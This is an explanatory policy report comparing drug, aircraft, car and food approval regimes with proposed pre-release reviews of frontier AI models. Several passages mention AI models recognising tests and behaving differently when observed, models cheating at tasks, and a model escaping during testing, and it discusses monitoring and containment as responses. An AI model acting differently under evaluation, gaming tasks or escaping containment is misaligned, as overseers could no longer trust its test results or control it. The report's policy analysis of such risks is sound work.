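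Cars have also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized an official emissions test, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, testers need evidence from conditions that don't look like a test.

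### What tests can still show

The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works, because a randomized trial can show that patients who take it do better than similar patients who don't. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors still don't fully understand why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder.

The same statistics apply to AI. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. So if a model does pass 3,000 in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar uses. If customers send it 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 failures daily. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures, an evaluator would need about three billion tests without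 a failure. Aircraft engineers don't have to fly a billion hours because they know how each part fails and can calculate how unlikely it is that several will fail together. AI developers don't yet have a theory that would let them do the same.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Drug trials come close, because patients in a trial are roughly like patients outside it and none of them are trying to make the drug fail. Tests of an AI model may be less representative, because some users try to make it misbehave and the company may change it after the tests. Drug trials are therefore a better argument for testing how a model handles everyday tasks than for trusting a claim that nobody can misuse it.

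Stanovsky and colleagues would base regulation on how AI is used instead of on test scores. They want a human to supervise AI in medicine, law and other high-risk work, with audits of what the system does there. Lower-risk products would carry warnings. This approach suits a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't cover a general model that a criminal uses for hacking or one that escapes during testing.

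Monitoring the model in use would cover more and, like the West Virginia road tests, would measure real behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only the result of an agent's work can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Watching each step can reveal it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the company changes the system significantly. Continuous monitoring would catch quick changes, and deeper reviews would follow new releases and serious incidents. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has started, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. It also fails once a company has let customers download a model and run it on their own computers.

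A safety case is meant to connect test results to a conclusion. Its author states a claim, such as that the model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and breaks it into parts that evidence can support. The author might show that the filters stopped expert testers, that the company can detect repeated attempts, and that thieves are unlikely to steal a copy of the model that lacks the filters. If one part fails, a reader can see how that affects the claim. Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR he thinks there is strong evidence that when current models cheat at tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task itself. A developer could use that kind of evidence in a safety case.

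British operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 men on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser signed off without checking properly.

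The safety cases that OpenAI has promised will need more sceptical review than the Nimrod's safety case received. The Illinois auditors won't provide it, since they will only check compliance with the statute.

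## Permission before sale in drugs, aircraft, cars and food

American officials must approve drugs, aircraft designs and new food additives before they can be sold, while the makers of most other food decide for themselves whether it is safe. For cars sold in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a new model's exhaust emissions, but the maker vouches for its safety. The European Union requires official approval of a new model's safety before sale.

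### Four routes to market

A drug company needs the FDA's consent before it tests a drug on people and again before it sells the drug. In between, it usually runs three phases of trials. The percentages below are rough figures from the FDA.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | What the company wants to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | What dose people can tolerate | About 70% |
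| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these figures mean that only about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Companies abandon most of the failures long before FDA reviewers rule on them. The reviewers have about ten months to decide on an ordinary drug and six on an urgent one, but they can go much faster when they have followed the trials closely. Pfizer and BioNTech requested emergency authorization for their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it on 11 December. Even a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so the FDA can require further studies after a drug goes on sale.

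Aircraft makers work with their regulator throughout the design.

1. The maker applies for a type certificate, and the FAA lists the safety rules that the design must meet. If a novel feature doesn't fit the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. The two sides agree how the maker will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
3. The maker does the work. Company employees whom the FAA has authorized to act for it do much of the checking.
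4. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and if the agency is satisfied it certifies the design.
5. The FAA also approves the factory, and each finished aircraft gets its own certificate.

The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years. A manufacturer can save time by applying to amend an old certificate, because the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, flew under an amended version of a certificate from 1967.

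In the United States, the carmaker attaches a label certifying that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks later. In the EU, the maker submits each new type of car to one national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and an approved laboratory tests examples of it. If the authority accepts the results, the maker may sell the car in every member country. The authority then checks from time to time that the factory is still building the car it approved. Makers can choose among the national authorities, which gives each authority a reason to be lenient. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine makers.

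European approval and the EPA's emissions certification both failed to catch Volkswagen's cheating on its diesel cars. European approval may still make cars safer, but that is hard to measure because Europe and America also have different safety standards. In 2015 Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared injuries in real crashes and found that cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side collisions, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers. Those mixed results probably reflect the different standards more than the difference in who checks them.

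A company that wants to use a new food additive files a petition with the FDA that identifies the chemical, lists the foods it will go into and the amounts, and includes safety studies. The law gives the FDA at most 180 days, but hard cases take far longer. Procter & Gamble petitioned for olestra, a fat substitute, in 1987, and the FDA approved it for snacks in 1996.

Companies can skip the petition for ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe, and the law does not require them to tell the FDA. Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined 451 safety judgements that companies had chosen to send the agency. Every judgement came from the maker's employees, employees of a consulting firm it had picked, or a panel selected by the maker or the consultants. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, and more than 130 went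 to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never reviewed. An approval rule for AI could have the same loophole if developers could exempt any model they judged no riskier than their last one.

### How the rules came about

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It sold the mixture without testing whether it was toxic, which no law required, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

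Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that many pregnant women took for nausea, tested that system. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. While she waited for better data, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug was causing the abnormalities.

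According to a Cato Institute article (2024), Kelsey was still reviewing thalidomide when its harm became known, and the FDA might well have approved it in the end, although people often credit her with rejecting it. Her delay saved American babies because people in other countries were already taking the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned about the danger until one of them allowed the drug, unless somebody had run better animal tests.

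Congress responded in 1962 by removing the time limit and requiring companies to prove that a drug is both safe and effective. It also gave the FDA control over human trials, because American doctors had been handing out thalidomide as an experimental drug with little supervision.

The aviation industry asked to be regulated because airlines and manufacturers believed that the public would not fly in large numbers until the government vouched for the aircraft. The first type certificates followed an act of 1926. In 1965, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the Chevrolet Corvair and the car industry's neglect of safety in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. A year later, Congress ordered the government to write safety standards for cars but let makers certify their own vehicles. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968.

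Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with making flying much safer. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The figure in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million. But aircraft designs had already needed type certification for more than 30 years by 1959, so that requirement alone can't explain the later improvement. Stricter rules, better engines, radar, simulators and lessons from crashes all came in the same decades, and there is no comparable unregulated aviation industry that would help separate their effects.

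### What drug approval has cost

The best-known case against approval is economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 drug law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active chemicals a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used figures from before the law to predict how many they would have introduced without it, based on the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He predicted 41 a year, so he blamed the law for the whole drop.

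He valued the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year. He subtracted the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work and added the cost of weaker price competition. The result was a net loss to patients equal to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

Peltzman's estimate of the waste depends on how quickly doctors learn which drugs don't work. If many of the old drugs had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would have stopped prescribing them after a few years, yet the typical drug had about the same market share four years after its introduction as one year after. But many illnesses get better by themselves, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for a long time without noticing.

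Peltzman's figures from medical experts also seem more favorable to the law than his conclusion. An American Medical Association panel assessed 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 and 94 introduced in 1964–70. By his reading, 20% of the earlier drugs had no proven benefit or were a poor buy compared with an alternative, against 10% of the later ones. There was about a 7% chance of a difference this large arising by luck, which he thought was too high to rely on the result. He also calculated that even if the difference were real, the savings would be smaller than the losses.

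Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that other things had changed at the same time. Chemists might already have found the easy drugs, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. The economists compared the United States with Britain, which did not legally require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. They estimated that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, with a range of 1.8 to 2.3 times.

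So approval was expensive, but Peltzman was wrong to blame the law for the whole decline. His study also left out safety, which he covered elsewhere. The FDA was already reviewing drugs for safety in the 1950s under the 1938 law, and companies introduced about 40 new ones a year. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove benefits in large trials. An AI approval system that looked only for severe dangers would resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 one, and might cost less.

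Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees for FDA reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that the typical approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attribute about two-thirds of the drop to the fees and deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost through drugs that later proved unsafe. They call the second figure an extreme upper limit because it assumes that the faster reviews were responsible for every drug withdrawn and that those drugs helped nobody. But it doesn't count harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

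Deadlines may have done harm that these totals don't show. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA approvals bunched just before the deadline, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to need severe warnings or leave the market. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the data contained errors and that the link was no longer statistically significant once they had corrected these and allowed for other causes. A Cato Institute brief (2021) reports that drugs approved during busy periods such as December also have more adverse effects, even after allowing for the disease, market size and the drug's novelty. The dispute isn't settled, but the possible harm is a reason to pay for more reviewers as well as set a deadline.

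### What car standards achieved without approval

NHTSA's economists have produced the fullest accounts of what the American car system did. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) adds up the effects of the federal motor vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019, using crash records from after the changes to cars. Safety features covered by the standards cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, and their benefits were worth $17.3 trillion. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of deaths prevented at more than 860,000.

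Car makers would have fitted some of these features anyway, so Simons and colleagues counted those separately. The features that makers added because of the rules cost $586 billion and brought benefits of $10.9 trillion. Most of that benefit is the value that economists put on people's lives and health. Counting only financial savings, such as avoided medical bills, lost earnings and car damage, the required features still brought benefits of $2.3 trillion, almost four times their cost. NHTSA was judging its own rules, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if its estimates contained a large error.

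In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that the rules might have achieved nothing because people who feel safer drive faster and less carefully. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number predicted from past trends and concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out the whole benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying.

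Researchers since then have found some riskier driving, but generally too little to cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as seat belt laws took effect and belt use rose. They found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers were killing more people outside their cars. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional stock-car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, although injuries still fell.

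NHTSA often estimates a safety device's value by comparing people's chances of surviving a crash with and without it. This method would miss any extra crashes the device caused, which may be one reason Cohen and Einav's estimate of the lives saved by seat belts was well below NHTSA's. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reported an earlier NHTSA estimate that belts accounted for more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved by vehicle safety technology from 1960 to 2012.

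Car regulation is therefore good evidence for public safety standards, but it doesn't support requiring companies to get permission for each new model. NHTSA could also learn from tens of thousands of fatal crashes every year.

### The two mistakes any approval system makes

Any authority that approves products will sometimes let through a dangerous one and sometimes block a safe one. Suppose that 100 new products come up for approval and 5 of them are dangerous. The authority's test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it blocks 4 dangerous products, misses 1, and blocks 9.5 of the 95 safe products. Most of the products it blocks are safe, even though the test sounds accurate.

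This can still be a good bargain. If each safe product would bring society $100 million, blocking 9.5 of them loses $950 million. Blocking the 4 dangerous ones is worth more than that if each would have done over $237.5 million of damage, about 2.4 times as much as a safe product does good. In general, approval pays when

harm ÷ benefit > ((1 − p) × f) ÷ (p × s)

where p is the share of products that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of safe products that it wrongly flags. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the test and on how common the danger is.

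| Situation | Dangerous products blocked | Safe products blocked | Harm must exceed benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 of 5 | 9.5 of 95 | 2.4 |
| The test wrongly flags only 1% | 4 of 5 | About 1 of 95 | 0.24 |
| It wrongly flags 1% but catches only 40% of dangerous products | 2 of 5 | About 1 of 95 | 0.5 |
| It flags half of everything, at random | 2.5 of 5 | 47.5 of 95 | 19 |
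| The original test, but only 1 product in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.8 of 1 | 99.9 of 999 | 125 |

If 5 of every 100 products are dangerous, banning them all blocks 95 safe products to stop 5 dangerous ones. The ban is justified only if a dangerous product does at least 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, and a random test does no better. When dangerous products are very rare, even a fairly good test blocks more than 100 safe products for every dangerous one, so it is justified only if a dangerous product would cause a catastrophe.

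Approval also delays the products that pass. If a six-month review costs society 5% of each product's value, the 85.5 safe products that get through lose $428 million in total. If each dangerous product would have done $1 billion of damage, approval still leaves society $2.6 billion better off. If each would have done $300 million, society ends up $178 million worse off, although the same test would have been worthwhile without the delay. But a wrongly blocked product can sometimes be approved later. If a drug company runs another trial and wins approval, patients lose only a few years of the drug's benefits.

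In the example, about 1.2% of approved products are dangerous, and withdrawal rates for real drugs are not far from that. Companies or regulators have withdrawn fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, were withdrawn. These rates include only drugs whose dangers somebody discovered and thought serious enough for withdrawal. No similar count exists for the good drugs that regulators blocked or that companies never developed because trials cost too much.

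### When approval is worth having, and whether AI qualifies

Approval makes most sense when a product can do severe, irreversible harm that buyers can't foresee. Passengers can't inspect an airliner, and one design fault can kill hundreds of them at once. An additive that causes cancer may not make people ill for decades. Car crashes are also deadly, but they happen one at a time and in large numbers, so NHTSA can spot a bad design in the records and order a repair before most of the cars have hurt anyone. According to the calculations, officials also need a test that separates dangerous products from safe ones. Such tests are excellent for aircraft and good for drugs.

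Frontier AI meets the first three conditions at least in part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, warned of severe and sometimes irreversible harm but noted that experts disagree about how likely it is. The dangers are hard for outsiders to see, and many potential victims, such as Hugging Face, never bought the product.

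Whether the harm is reversible depends partly on how a company releases a model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off in minutes, which is much easier than repairing a million cars. Nobody can take back a model that customers have downloaded or thieves have copied. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models, and also for any model whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

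The test is the weakest part of the case, and its accuracy depends on the danger being tested for. A hacking test will rarely flag a harmless model by mistake, but it can easily miss a dangerous one. That resembles the third row of the table, where the test misses most of the dangerous products but requiring approval is still worthwhile if a dangerous product would do more than half as much harm as a safe one does good. However, 3 of the 97 or so products that passed would be dangerous, compared with 5 of the original 100. Officials with such a test could justify holding back the models it flagged, but they could not honestly call the others safe. They would also have to judge the safeguards, since a model that can hack may be safe to sell if its filters work.

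Tests for loss of control are worse. If evaluators can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed, their verdict could be close to the random one in the fourth row, and requiring approval on that basis would mostly cause delay. Regulators could still require a developer to show that its monitoring and containment would work if the model misbehaved, which is easier to check.

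Any approval of an AI model would have to be quick. OpenAI dropped one version of Astra planned for October and released another in November, so a ten-month review like the FDA's would outlast several versions. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Officials could review only what had changed, as the FAA does with amended aircraft designs, but they might miss how the new parts affect the old ones.

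For accidents that happen during testing, the FDA's permission to start human trials is a better model than its permission to sell a drug. Congress gave the agency control over human trials because thalidomide had reached American patients as an experiment, before anyone had approved it for sale. The equivalent for AI would be for officials to review a company's containment plan before it starts testing an agent with hacking skills. FDA reviewers have 30 days to object to a drug trial, and reviewing a containment plan should not take longer.

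## Proposals to let governments hold back an AI release

Most proposals for AI would give officials less power than the FDA has over drugs. Of the main ones, only a plan from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would make it a crime to release a model without a certificate. The rest would have the government, or evaluators it recognizes, examine the most capable models, but they differ on whether anyone could then stop a release and on what grounds. The Trump administration has already held back two companies' models, though no law sets out how to do so.

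### What the administration does now

On 2 June 2026 Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary review with the companies. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a review with roughly these steps.

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides.
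2. If the model counts, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that thinks officials have misjudged its model can't rely on the order in court.

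Officials finished the framework by their deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Because the administration has kept the text confidential, most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources, including those in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose weights the company keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Testing at that stage gives more relevant results, but it is more likely to delay the release because the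 review can't overlap much with development.

On 9 September, 28 groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret, but argued that Congress needs to see the rest before it writes its own rules.

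The administration has also gone beyond voluntary review. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported, presumably because it couldn't quickly check everyone's nationality. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman agreed but told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

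Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, and officials decided case by case who could use it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). In effect, OpenAI needed permission to sell its product, three weeks after Trump had signed an order ruling out permits. There was no published test, no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". A statute could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them, which may explain why some critics of regulation want one.

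### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week as the order. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reproduced the blueprint with comments for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test for dangers such as hacking, weapons and loss of control, check the safeguards and recommend changes. The company would publish the findings and its response, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

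Fatima Khan calls this design "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks it is workable for most risks but weak for the worst ones, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Publicity would still put some pressure on companies, since one that ignored a published warning would struggle to explain itself to customers, or to a jury if something went wrong.

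She also worries that state laws would be gone before the federal system works. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, which Congress could do in a day. But CAISI has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and may need years to develop one.

Anthropic's position has changed since 2025, when it backed only transparency laws. Amodei writes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer systems. He wants compulsory testing of models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as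 the FAA can with aircraft, with protection against political favouritism in how it uses that power.

The company's detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more tentative. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each company's risk reports and publish its opinion. Anthropic firmly recommends fines for skipping evaluations and a ban on misleading statements. It offers the power to block models only as a set of options, under which an agency could act on four grounds:

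- The company did not complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

In the strictest version, the agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and it would have to sue and persuade a judge instead of issuing an order itself. This would protect companies well against arbitrary decisions, but officials could do nothing about a danger they had spotted if the company and its evaluator had both missed it.

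The framework is also less like FAA-style approval than the proposal in Amodei's essay. A company would publish its safety document when it released a model, and the agency would look for violations in reports on models already in use. If it found one, it could stop the company from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict the existing ones. Anthropic suggests policymakers could start with a lighter system and revisit the choice as models and evaluators improve.

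### The bills in Congress

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create a kind of emergency brake, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. It would not make companies ask permission to release a model.

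1. Each of the largest developers hires a private verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.
2. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Unless the danger is too urgent, the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem.
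4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
5. The company can demand a fast hearing, in which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

An order could therefore hold a model back for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh case. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The hypothetical company that stood to lose $200 million by waiting three months could be fined as much as $900 million in that time, so obeying would be much cheaper.

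The bill would let the government hold back a release only in an emergency. The risk must be "imminent", meaning present or impending, and the bill sets the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the state laws. A verifier might find a company's safeguards too weak but be unable to show that a disaster is close. Verifiers generally judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but failing that test wouldn't by itself allow an emergency order.

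The bill's limited coverage may be a bigger weakness. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the current threshold.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. The bill (US Senate, 2025) would forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations without taking part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Companies would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would report its findings, but companies would not have to pass the tests.

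The bill sets no time limit for the testing, so officials could delay a release indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more material, and a company could argue that it had taken part as soon as it submitted the model. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would total $90 million over three months, less than the hypothetical company would lose by waiting. The bill's definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which every chatbot sometimes does.

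The American AI Security Act comes closest to a true review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with details of its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work.

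Khanna would go furthest. In September he called for a federal agency, like those for nuclear power and airplanes, to certify that a company can contain its model and shut it down (Khanna, 2026). On 28 September he announced a bill that would also place auditors who report to the agency inside every frontier laboratory, and ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). The bill is called the Human Control Over AI Act, according to *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026).

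None of the three introduced bills is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Legisletter's June 2026 page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not moved since the day it was introduced. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The new Congress may be more receptive than the current one, whose House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary.

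The first table compares who would have to submit to a review, and the second who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Status | Who is covered | Who tests | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order and framework | In force; framework finished in August | Models the NSA director judges dangerous enough; reportedly closed models only | Officials from several agencies | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
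| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | The "most capable" models; no threshold yet | CAISI | A deadline that Congress would set |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Developers above 10^25 calculations with large AI revenue or spending | Independent evaluator; perhaps a public agency later | No fixed period; risk reports every six months |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Models above 10^26; verifiers only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed private verifiers | Continuous |
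| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Models above 10^26 | Energy Department | No limit |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 2026 | Commerce Department rules would settle details | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 |
| Khanna's plan | Announced September 2026 | Frontier laboratories | A new agency, with auditors inside the laboratories | None announced |

| Proposal | Who can say no | Grounds | If the review is late | How a company can object |
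|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order and framework | Nobody, on paper | None | Company may release | No rights under the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None; CAISI only recommends | Company may release | By publishing its response |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Release doesn't wait for a review | In court, on a fast track |
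| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release doesn't wait for a review | Hearing, then federal courts |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, indirectly | Company hasn't taken part or supplied material | Unclear | No special procedure |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Company hasn't carried out its recommendations | Company may release | No special procedure reported |
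| Khanna's plan | The new agency | No certificate | None announced | None announced |

### When the reviewers run out of time

The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint both let a company release its model if the government misses the deadline. Suppose the NSA has enough staff for two reviews at a time, each review takes the full 60 days, and six companies submit models on the same day. After 60 days, the agency would have finished two reviews, and the other four companies could release their models unreviewed.

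If one of the six models is dangerous and the agency picks two at random to review, it has a one in three chance of reviewing the dangerous one. If a review catches 80% of dangerous models, the agency would catch this one only about 27% of the time. A company with doubts about its model might choose to submit it when the agency was busiest.

An alternative is to hold every model until its review is finished. In the example, two companies would wait 60 days, two would wait 120 and two would wait 180. That might be tolerable after an unusual rush. But if six models arrived every 60 days, the backlog would grow by four each time and reach 24 after 360 days. Under this rule, a government could also stop most AI releases by cutting the agency's budget.

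Congress ended automatic permission for drugs in 1962, after thalidomide. The FDA could manage the change partly because new drugs arrive slowly and stay useful for decades.

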